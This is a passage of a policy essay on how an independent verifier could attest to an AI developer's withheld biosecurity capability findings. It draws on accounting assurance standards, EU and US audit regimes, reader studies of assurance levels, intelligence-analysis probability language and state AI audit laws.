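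The best-known American example is the AICPA's System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. A company that stores other firms' data wants to show that its security works without publishing the details of its defenses. A SOC 2 report describes the accountant's tests and their results, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A SOC 3 report contains management's claim that its controls work, a short description of the system, and the accountant's report. KPMG describes SOC 2 as a detailed report for customers, their auditors and other specified parties, and SOC 3 as a short report that companies can distribute more widely.

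A public report and a restricted one can come from the same examination. *SOC 3 Reports*, a service page from the accounting firm PBMares, explains that the tests for SOC 2 also support the SOC 3 opinion, and that the public SOC 3 report leaves out the detailed testing tables. The public therefore gets less detail but the same assurance.

This arrangement works because the criteria are public. The AICPA publishes the "Trust Services Criteria" that both reports use, and a comparison of SOC reports on the US Department of Labor's website (2022) links to them. Someone who reads only the SOC 3 report can look up the requirements the company met. If D and V issued both kinds of report but kept T secret, the short one would be much less useful.

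The SOC model also depends on companies keeping the detailed report private. ANS (2025), a technology services company, posted its full SOC 2 report on its website. That was probably harmless, since ANS could judge the risk to its own systems. But if D posted a detailed report on M's biological abilities, it could harm people who had no say in the decision. V should therefore leave hazardous material out of both reports and keep it in an annex that authorized readers can consult in a secure room but not take away.

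### What happened when the EU required public audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a larger test of publishing audits that contain secrets. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) traces the interest in such checks to doubts about whether platforms' own data are reliable and complete. There are similar doubts about AI developers' system cards.

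The European Commission's rules for Digital Services Act (DSA) audits call for reasonable assurance. Auditors grade each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). They can also disclaim an opinion, and KPMG found that some did in the first year. Where an opinion isn't positive, auditors must recommend improvements, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

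Platforms send the audit to the European Commission and their national regulator as soon as it is complete. The Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* confirms that they must also publish it. Article 42 of the DSA lets a platform remove information from the public version if it believes publication could expose confidential information, weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. The platform must still give regulators the complete report and explain why it removed anything. The audited company therefore decides what to remove, but a regulator can compare the two versions.

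There seems to be no public count of how much the platforms removed from their reports before publication. Google labels its published implementation report, in which it responds to the auditor, a "Non-Confidential Version", but the label does not show how much Google left out. Still, KPMG found that the reports published in the first year generally included detailed test procedures and a conclusion for each article of the law.

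Most of the audit opinions under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) were negative. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 19 services, which auditors assessed against 178 obligations. According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, 18 received negative reports, and only Wikipedia did not. In the second cycle, Gjorgjiev (2026) counts 19 negative opinions among 23 services. The pornographic site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Temu and XNXX had not published their opinions with the rest.

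The detailed results look much better. KPMG (2026) puts the share of positive opinions at 72% in the first year and 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These shares must refer to individual obligations, because nearly every service's overall opinion was negative. One failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

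V could easily create the same problem by giving a single grade to a long report on M, because readers couldn't tell whether a poor grade reflected a minor reporting error or a wrong finding about T. Separate conclusions would be more useful, and V could publish them without revealing the underlying evidence. V should also avoid the DSA's word "negative", which readers could confuse with "negative assurance". Compact equates a negative DSA opinion with both qualified and adverse opinions, so the word doesn't show how serious the failure was.

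The DSA audits also had trouble with criteria. Many legal duties are too general to test directly, and DSA Observatory found that the reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. D has the same conflict of interest when it writes T. Because the reports included the benchmarks, outsiders could at least see who had set them and argue for better ones.

### A public threshold with a secret annex

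The most promising arrangement for D and V is a public threshold with a restricted test annex. The public document would include:

- the ability that T describes and the type of person it concerns
- the kinds of test D will use, the scoring rules, and how D will count refusals
- the mark for each test and the rule for combining the results
- the version of M that D tested and which safeguards were on

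The annex would hold the questions, answer keys and prompts. V and a few government specialists would see all of it. If D withheld part of the annex from V, V would have a scope limitation.

D could still make the real decision in the annex. Suppose the public pass mark is 80%. If D writes hard questions, M scores 70% and counts as safe. If D writes easy ones, M scores 85% and crosses T. The public text is the same in both cases, so readers can't know what standard M met. If D could easily reverse the finding by changing only the annex, then the annex contains part of the criteria, and the public doesn't have access to them.

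D can reduce this problem by comparing M with people. Suppose the public rule is that M reaches the mark on a test if it outscores the average specialist. Specialists might score 65% on the hard questions and 80% on the easy ones. M outscores them on both sets, so changing the difficulty no longer changes the result. But McCaslin and colleagues note that people who lack time, tools or motivation may set an artificially low mark, which would make M look more dangerous than it is. D should therefore publish how many specialists took the test, their qualifications and the conditions under which they took it.

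V also has to judge whether the secret questions measure the ability in T, since even a fair comparison on irrelevant questions would not be evidence about that ability. The IAASB lets V state in its summary that it evaluated whether the criteria were suitable. For an annex, V should say this and name the kinds of expert who helped. A government institute could also read the annex and publicly acknowledge that it suits the purpose.

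D should also fix the annex before testing M, so that it can't drop the questions M answers too well. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer tells British and American government institutes in advance which results would raise its risk rating. At least three of five conditions would have to hold, one of which is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks. D could likewise deposit its annex with the institutes in advance and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Outsiders couldn't read the annex, but the institutes could later confirm that D hadn't altered it.

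D will need new questions for later models, because old ones may leak into training data or become too easy. V's report should disclose any change to the annex and whether V checked that the new version is about as demanding as the old one. Otherwise, M's successor could appear safer only because the questions changed.

V might write a detailed report for the annex's readers and a short one for everyone else. The two must reach the same conclusion, because a clean public report would be misleading if the one officials read contained an exception. If a flaw in the annex leads V to qualify the detailed report, V must also qualify the public one, even if it can describe the flaw only in general terms.

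With these conditions, a restricted annex works for most withheld findings, but not if D considers T itself too dangerous to publish. V could then report to a government that knows T, under a restriction on use, but couldn't issue an AI-bio attestation. V should also make D agree not to advertise the restricted report, because "independently verified against a confidential threshold" would give the public V's name without a standard to judge M by.

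## Do readers notice the difference between the levels?

V's level of assurance informs the public only if readers notice it and adjust their trust. If people find "nothing has come to our attention" as convincing as "in our opinion", D can buy the cheaper limited-assurance report and gain the same trust. Researchers have tested how people respond to the two levels, mostly by showing them environmental reports from invented companies.

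### What readers think an audit promises

The "expectation gap" is the difference between what users expect from an auditor's work and what auditors believe it provides. For example, an investor might take a clean audit to mean that nobody at the company is committing fraud, although the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance that the accounts are free from material misstatement.

Readers can misunderstand the auditor's words or the work behind them. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) reviews decades of research on both problems. One early study found that accountants and shareholders understood the phrase "true and fair view" differently. In later studies, investors and auditors agreed on what the words meant but still disagreed about how much work an auditor should do before signing. V could therefore write a clear conclusion about M and still mislead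 readers who assume V ran its own tests.

The gap can hurt V as well as its readers. Suppose V gives a clean limited assurance report on D's safety claim, and a user later shows that M crosses T. Readers who thought V had rerun D's tests will blame V for missing the danger, even if V did everything its report described.

Recent evidence suggests that the expectation gap is narrowing for ordinary financial audits. Bhaskar and colleagues expected a wider gap for limited assurance because fewer investors know what it involves. They describe their study as the first on expectation gaps in sustainability reporting, but *Evidence of an expectation gap for greenhouse gas emissions assurance* (2012) had already looked for one among shareholders, companies that report emissions, and the people who check those reports.

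### Careful readers adjust too little

Bhaskar and colleagues recruited 117 MBA students to stand in for ordinary investors, and 110 auditors with an average of 8.7 years' experience. All of them read about an electronics manufacturer under pressure to use less fresh water, then its claim to have beaten its water target, then an accountant's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. In the limited version, the accountant stated that the work was substantially less in scope than an examination.

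Participants then rated, from 1 to 11, how confident they were that the water disclosure was fairly stated, how likely it was to be accurate, and how likely it was to be complete. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |

The students noticed the level of assurance, but they adjusted their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did. The two groups roughly agreed about reasonable assurance, but the students trusted limited assurance more than the auditors did. Most companies buy limited assurance, and fewer than 10% of the large US companies that publish sustainability reports choose reasonable assurance.

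The evidence for this gap is moderate. Bhaskar and colleagues found that students adjusted less than auditors (p = 0.042), but they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The auditors' ratings are only a benchmark, since nobody knows how much confidence the report deserved. KPMG, which sells both kinds of assurance, helped fund the research.

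The students were also unusually attentive readers. The researchers asked them which level of assurance the report gave, corrected anyone who answered wrongly, and made them try again before they rated anything. The study therefore shows how people respond once someone has made sure they know the level, which nobody will do for the readers of a system card.

The separate ratings are somewhat more encouraging for safety claims, where the main worry is that D left something out. Under limited assurance, the students rated the disclosure about 6.8 for accuracy and 5.9 for completeness. Under reasonable assurance, the figures were 7.4 and 6.7. The students seem to have understood that an accountant can more easily check what a company reports than what it omits.

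The students also thought slightly better of managers who had chosen reasonable assurance, though that result was weak. The auditors did not, perhaps because they knew how common limited assurance is. If the public reads D's choice of level as a sign of D's honesty, V should say in its report who made that choice.

### Some readers see no difference

Sheldon (2016), in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, found less reason for optimism. He recruited people online who had bought stock in the past year and showed them four greenhouse gas emissions figures for an invented drinks company. Each participant saw emissions that were about 60% below the industry average, at the average, or about 60% above it. An accountant's report gave limited assurance on all four figures, reasonable assurance on all four, or a mixture.

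The level of assurance had no detectable effect on how credible people found the figures. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of zero, ratings averaged 1.73 for limited assurance and 1.91 for reasonable assurance, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sheldon also asked people directly how much verification the accountant's report provided, and again found no significant difference.

Those results exclude nearly half of the 734 participants, who failed one of Sheldon's two basic questions about the assurance they had just read about. Of those excluded, 246 failed a question about whether the accountant had verified all four figures in the same way, and another 102 passed it but didn't know how many methods of verification the report described. Some were probably rushing to collect their $2.50, but people who skim a news story may read no more carefully.

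Sheldon did find a difference when he asked about the reliability of the company's report as a whole. People found the report more reliable with reasonable assurance when the company's emissions were worse than average, but more reliable with *limited* assurance when emissions were better than average.

Sheldon suggests that readers were reacting to the limited report's statement that a higher level of assurance exists. Readers may infer that a company that seems trustworthy didn't need more thorough checking, but they may wonder why a company that is doing badly avoided it.

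This pattern is tentative. Sheldon found it in additional analyses after his main measure showed nothing, and his statistical tests gave inconsistent results. Half of the pattern is also missing from the later journal article, *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance on the believability* (Sheldon and Jenkins, 2020), which covers 153 readers and reports no differences when the company performed badly. Sheldon and Jenkins still warn that a company with good news could use limited assurance to make its report more believable.

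D's safety claim is good news for D. If the half of the pattern that held up also applies to AI, V's cautious wording could make the claim more persuasive than a thorough examination would. The evidence is too weak for me to expect this, but V shouldn't assume that a warning always lowers readers' confidence.

Sheldon also showed 94 people the emissions figures without any accountant's report. Of these, 82 thought someone had verified the figures to some extent, and 69 thought the level of verification was at least medium. Readers of a system card may similarly assume that someone outside D has checked its biological findings. D could easily correct this assumption by writing "no outside party has checked this finding" wherever that is true.

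### Why the studies disagree

Bhaskar and colleagues cite two experiments, from 2003 and 2009, as evidence that investors have more confidence in reasonable assurance than in limited assurance, but Sheldon cites the same two as leaving the question open.

Differences in the readers and the questions are the more likely reasons the two studies' results differ. Sample size doesn't explain it, because each study had roughly 60 ordinary readers at each of the two levels. Bhaskar's team tested business students and corrected their mistakes about the level. They also asked how confident people were "given the assurance report", which directed attention to the accountant's work. Sheldon recruited a broader group, and his main question was about the company's figures.

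If this explanation is right, people can distinguish the levels when they have some training and someone points them to the report. V can't count on either condition when it publishes for a general audience.

### Putting the contrast in both reports

The IAASB addresses this problem in paragraph 69(k)(ii) of ISAE 3000, which requires limited assurance reports to warn that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The standard requires no matching sentence in a reasonable assurance report.

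Low and Boo (2012), in *Do contrasting statements improve users' understanding of different assurance levels conveyed in assurance reports?*, tested whether readers understand a report's level of assurance better when the report compares it with the other level. Each participant read one report, which gave either limited or reasonable assurance. Some reports included "contrasting statements" that compared the amount of evidence and the level of assurance with those of the other kind of report. Low and Boo also measured how much each participant already knew about assurance.

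By comparing these groups, they could test three possible rules.

| Which reports contain the contrast? | Could less-informed readers tell the levels apart? | Could better-informed readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| Limited assurance only, as the rules then required | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes, more strongly |

The IAASB strengthened its warning in 2013, after this experiment, but still requires it only in limited assurance reports. The stronger wording may help somewhat, but Sheldon's limited assurance reports also said that the work was "substantially less in scope", and his readers perceived about the same amount of verification at both levels.

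A warning about limited assurance is useful even in a report that gives reasonable assurance, because most people read only one report and have nothing to compare it with. Without the warning, someone who sees only the higher level wouldn't learn that a lower one exists.

Since the IAASB doesn't fix the exact words of the report, V could add a contrast voluntarily:

> We give reasonable assurance, the higher of two levels that accountants offer. For a limited assurance report, we would have done less checking and been more likely to miss an error.

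This takes V two sentences and reveals nothing about biology. The main risk is that it sounds like an advertisement. Low and Boo tested whether readers could tell the levels apart, not whether they trusted each level by the right amount. A reader could correctly rank reasonable assurance above limited assurance and still trust both far too much.

That is especially dangerous for safety claims, because even the higher level can miss an ability that nobody knows how to draw out of the model. V should therefore add a second warning, such as "Neither level can rule out abilities that current tests fail to reveal."

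### How intelligence analysts separate likelihood from confidence

Like V, US intelligence analysts examine secret evidence and report conclusions to people who mostly can't see it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets out their analytic standards in *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (ICD 203, 2015), which distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment.

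For likelihood, ICD 203 gives seven steps, each with a range:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

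An analyst's confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence and on how well the analyst understands the subject. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

Auditors have no direct way to express both how likely something is and how confident they are in that judgment. Suppose V studies model M for two months and finds that it is almost exactly at T. V might judge with high confidence that M has a roughly even chance of crossing T. V then spends a few days on model N, which scores far below its threshold. V might think N is very unlikely to cross, but have low confidence in that judgment.

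Under the accounting rules, V would probably disclaim a conclusion on M and could give a clean limited assurance report on N. The public would not learn from the type of conclusion that M was a close call. In the style of ICD 203, V could tell them, and could write this about N:

> N is very unlikely (5–20%) to cross the threshold. We have low confidence in this judgment because we had only a few days with the model.

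Most people would find this easier to understand than "nothing has come to our attention". But V would be giving its own judgment about N rather than just checking whether D's statement is fair. V would need enough biological expertise to defend the figure, and a range like 5–20% might look more precise than the evidence allows.

Intelligence analysts started attaching numbers to words for probability because even experts disagree about what those words mean. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had approved it what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

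Publishing a table of definitions only partly solves this. Wintle and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), asked 924 people online to interpret the expressions in ICD 203. On average, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the words. Letting people click through to the table, or hover over a word to see its range, didn't substantially help.

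Readers did better when the explanation was in the text in front of them, both in the Wintle team's study of probabilities and in Low and Boo's study of assurance levels. If V defines "limited assurance" only in an appendix or behind a link, most readers probably won't look it up.

ICD 203 is less helpful on confidence because it has no numerical scale for "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence. Those words can be as vague as "limited" and "reasonable", so V would still have to explain what it did and what it couldn't check.

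### From investors to policymakers and journalists

The discouraging results probably apply to AI-bio attestations better than the encouraging ones do. Many of Sheldon's participants missed basic facts about the accountant's report even with it in front of them. People who see one line about M in a news story will have even less chance to notice the level of assurance. The MBA students' partial success depended on reading the report and answering questions about it, which few members of the public will do.

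Among policymakers, a regulator who handles attestations every month could learn what the levels mean, like the better-informed readers in Low and Boo's experiment. A legislator who sees one attestation a year is closer to the less-informed group, unless a staff member explains the levels. V can brief a regulator in person, but not every legislator who later quotes the report.

Journalists are few, but they matter because most people will read their summary and never open V's report. They also have to shorten what V wrote. In January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. The New York Times headline was "C.I.A. Now Favors Lab Leak Theory to Explain Covid's Origins", which reported the origin the CIA thought more likely but left out its low confidence.

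The assurance level of V's report could get lost in the same way. People also often confuse assurance with an audit, according to *Limited vs reasonable assurance: understanding the differences* by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. It quotes a specialist who points out that even a reasonable assurance engagement on sustainability is not a "sustainability audit". A headline that called M "independently audited" would leave out the level of assurance and confuse assurance with an audit.

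People may also respond differently when the subject is biosecurity. Investors in these experiments could judge whether the company's water use or emissions figures seemed plausible. Readers of an attestation about a withheld finding have much less information to judge by, so they might pay more attention to V's level of assurance, or ignore it and rely on what they already think of D. Biological weapons are also more frightening than water use, and a frightened reader may treat any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the finding.

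None of the experiments described here shows what a policymaker would do. The students' confidence rose by 0.89 points on an 11-point scale when the company had reasonable assurance, but nobody knows whether a shift of that size would change a regulator's decision about whether to let D release M.

V could test whether readers notice the difference before it publishes its first attestation. It could give some journalists a limited assurance report and others a reasonable assurance report on the same invented model, and ask each for a headline and a two-sentence summary. V could then show policy staff only those summaries and ask whether they would want more testing before the model's release. If their answers were the same for both levels, V would need to rewrite its report.

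## What gives an auditor's grade its weight, and does AI have it?

A reader can understand what "reasonable assurance" means and still doubt that V obtained it, because V's evidence is secret and the reader can't check it. Readers of an accountant's report usually can't check the evidence either, but they know that the accountant follows a professional code and could lose a license, that inspectors may review the work, and that investors who lose money may sue. An AI verifier can copy the accountants' wording without being subject to any of these constraints.

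### The rules behind the signature

The IAASB wrote ISAE 3000 on the premise that everyone on the team follows the international code of ethics for accountants, which includes rules on independence, or requirements at least as demanding. It also assumed that their firm applies the IAASB's quality control standard (ISQC 1 in the 2013 text, since replaced by ISQM 1) or an equally demanding one.

A biosecurity organization could meet both conditions, because the IAASB lets competent people who aren't accountants use the standard. But a practitioner may claim to follow ISAE 3000 only after meeting its requirements, rather than a selection of them, and saying the work was done "by reference to" the standard doesn't change this. The report's title should also help readers distinguish it from the work of people who don't have to follow the same ethical rules.

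Under the quality-control rules, one partner takes responsibility for the whole engagement and must have learned assurance through "extensive training and practical application". If the law or the firm's policy calls for a second review, someone else examines the team's main judgments and part of its file, and the partner can't date the report until that review is complete. The file should let an experienced outsider understand what the team did and why. Firms ordinarily finish it within 60 days of the report and keep it for at least five years.

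When a finding is withheld, V's working papers may be the only record that could later show that V read 8 transcripts when it claimed to have read 80. But D may insist that V read everything in a locked room and take no notes away, which would leave V with almost no working papers. V should therefore agree with D in advance that the papers will stay sealed in a secure place, preferably one that D doesn't control.

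Licensing and liability come mostly from national law. The IAASB requires the partner to hold a license only where the law requires one, and it leaves each country's courts to decide whether a practitioner owes any legal duty to the people who rely on a report.

### How often do auditors fall short?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the auditors of US listed companies for more than twenty years. Each year it inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its most quoted statistic is the "Part I.A" deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the PCAOB believes the firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms.

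| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **These four combined** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The four biggest firms had done better in 2020, when their combined deficiency rate was 12%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Auditors of brokerage firms do much worse. Inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

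Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so the 2023 results don't show that auditors botched a quarter of all audits. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports that in 2024, inspectors chose 48 of EY's audits for their risk and found 17 of them (35%) deficient. Of the other 16 audits they inspected, only one was deficient. Sixteen audits are too few for a precise estimate, but the overall rate of 28% probably overstated the problem in EY's ordinary work. However, inspectors read only part of each audit, so they can also miss problems.

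A deficient audit can also reach the right answer. Only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed at these firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). That is reassuring, although the center represents audit firms and the figure counts only errors that came to light. The PCAOB sees the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but has no direct access to the company's books, so it often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong. The deficiency rate measures how often auditors skipped work that the opinion needed, not how often they missed an error, so it can't serve as the "detection risk" in the earlier formula.

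EY attributes the fall to 8% to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, casts doubt on that explanation. The trend of earlier years pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and the post puts the odds that chance explains the whole drop from 2024 at about 1 in 14,000.

He suspects that the PCAOB's board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though he admits this is speculation. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%. Penalties on auditors fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

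Both explanations may be partly true. Outsiders can't settle the matter because US law keeps draft inspection reports confidential. The law also keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Even in accounting, the public has to trust an inspector whose evidence it can't see, and an inspector of AI-bio attestations would have to withhold more.

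### How Wirecard kept its clean opinions

Wirecard was a German payments company that reported large profits from partners in Asia. It told its auditor, EY's German firm, that much of the resulting cash was in bank accounts controlled by a trustee. EY gave Wirecard clean opinions for about a decade.

The obvious check was to ask the bank. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY, in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018, did not get confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

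An auditor who can't confirm such a large balance is supposed to disclaim an opinion or withdraw. But those rules apply only when the auditor decides the available evidence isn't good enough. EY accepted a weaker substitute, so it had no scope limitation to report and gave a clean opinion.

Wirecard later hired KPMG to investigate. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could neither confirm nor rule out that the partners' revenue existed, because it hadn't received the necessary records. Days earlier, Wirecard had told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence. D could describe a disclaimer from V in much the same way.

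EY finally refused to sign Wirecard's 2019 accounts in June 2020, after two banks in the Philippines said that documents about a missing €1.9 billion were false. Wirecard then announced that the money, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days. EY said it had been the target of an elaborate fraud. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new clients such as listed companies.

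EY had a license, a code of ethics and a quality-control system throughout its audits of Wirecard. Yet journalists raised the alarm years before EY refused to sign off on the accounts, partly by visiting the addresses of Wirecard's supposed partners in Asia. No journalist could check a withheld finding this way, so V has to be stricter than EY was about confirming evidence at its source, including outside experts' grades.

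### Should the developer pay?

Companies normally pay their own auditors. Critics object that an auditor who wants next year's fee has a reason to accept doubtful evidence. The problem could be worse in AI because there are few developers. A large accounting firm can lose one of its thousands of clients without much harm, but a verifier with three clients might have to lay off staff if it lost one.

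Reputation disciplines auditors only if people eventually discover their mistakes. The usual defense of auditors is that their good name is worth more to them than any single fee. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron was exposed. But if V wrongly endorses "M does not cross T", the error may never come to light unless somebody misuses M, and by then it is too late to prevent the harm.

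Defenders can also point out that someone other than the company's executives can make the choice. In US listed companies, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can already demand an outside audit, could do the same. This helps if the directors really are independent, though D still pays.

Public funding would not remove all pressure either. The PCAOB is funded by a fee that every listed company and broker-dealer must pay, so no company can punish it by withholding money. But the budget cuts still reduced that fee by 18.4%, to $306 million. A verifier that depended on a government could come under pressure when that government wanted a model released quickly.

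Some experimental evidence counts against having clients pay their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a test group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself.

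Brundage and colleagues want AI companies and researchers to urgently explore other payment models. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. The Gujarat arrangement looks like the best model for withheld safety claims. All developers would pay into a fund, and someone other than D would choose V.

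### Illinois requires an audit but not a level

Of the three US states with frontier AI laws (California, Illinois and New York), only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year from 2028.

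The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and doesn't have to decide whether a model is dangerous. One of those rules forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the annual audit could cover a claim such as "M does not cross T". But a wrong claim doesn't break the rule if D made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. If D had tested M honestly but failed to draw out its full ability, an auditor could find that D complied even though M crossed T.

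The act calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name a level of assurance. American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for financial statement audits, which provide reasonable assurance. A lawyer could therefore argue that Illinois expects the higher level, but those rules don't explain how to audit an AI safety framework. The auditor must also report whether the developer has "substantially complied", although the IAASB considers similar wording too imprecise for describing criteria.

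The table compares the auditor's position under the act with that of someone who audits a US listed company.

| | Auditor of a listed company | Auditor under the Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Level of assurance | Reasonable | None named |
| Independence | Detailed rules on financial ties, jobs and other services | No financial interest in either direction, and no pay that depends on the result |
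| Competence | License and PCAOB registration | "Demonstrated competence", including experience with frontier safety specialists |
| Quality control | The firm must have a system, which the PCAOB examines | No system required, but the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and how it manages them |
| Inspection of files | Every year, or at least every three years | None |
| Penalties for the auditor | Fines and bans | None in the act |

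The developer, by contrast, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act. New York's law also expressly rules out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while California's has no comparable provision. A careless auditor might still be sued for breach of contract or negligence, but a member of the public would struggle to win such a case.

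The Illinois act deals directly with secrecy. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact material for public safety, among other reasons, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

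These provisions would suit a withheld finding, but they have two weaknesses. The limits on notes could leave no working papers to inspect. The act also gives state officials access to the report only "with redactions", whereas EU regulators receive the complete audits of online platforms.

### California registers auditors

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI audits. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third-party verification organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

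California's AB 1405 seems to go further than Illinois in regulating the auditors themselves. According to CalMatters' summary of a June version of the bill, auditors could not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it. They also had to turn down an audit if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state could investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. If those provisions survived in the final law, California has a penalty that would deter AI auditors from breaking the rules.

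The registry may have little to do with frontier models at first. A 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires an independent auditor to perform, and California's frontier AI law requires none. Registration also doesn't prove that an auditor is good. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a committee hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust". The Chamber's point about standards is sound, although it represents businesses that might have to pay for audits. Even with registration or SB 813's verification scheme, readers wouldn't know how much work V did unless V also stated its level of assurance.

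### Promises without penalties

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026). It is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty. The term "external auditor" also leaves open whether the assurance would be reasonable or limited.

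Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same (ANI, September 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Omitted tests are the hardest thing to check in a safety claim, and an evaluator who works inside D for months could see which tests D left out of its report.

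Working so closely with D's staff also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. People become less skeptical of colleagues they know and like, which accountants call a familiarity threat. The developers could reduce this threat by rotating evaluators, letting them publish without permission, and giving someone else the power to dismiss them. Good access is not itself a level of assurance, so an embedded evaluator would still have to state one in a signed conclusion.

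### Who would inspect the verifiers?

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could punish poor work by revoking an auditor's accreditation. They also want an accreditation program with several tiers and specialty endorsements. Several co-authors work for organizations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they are partly proposing oversight of themselves.

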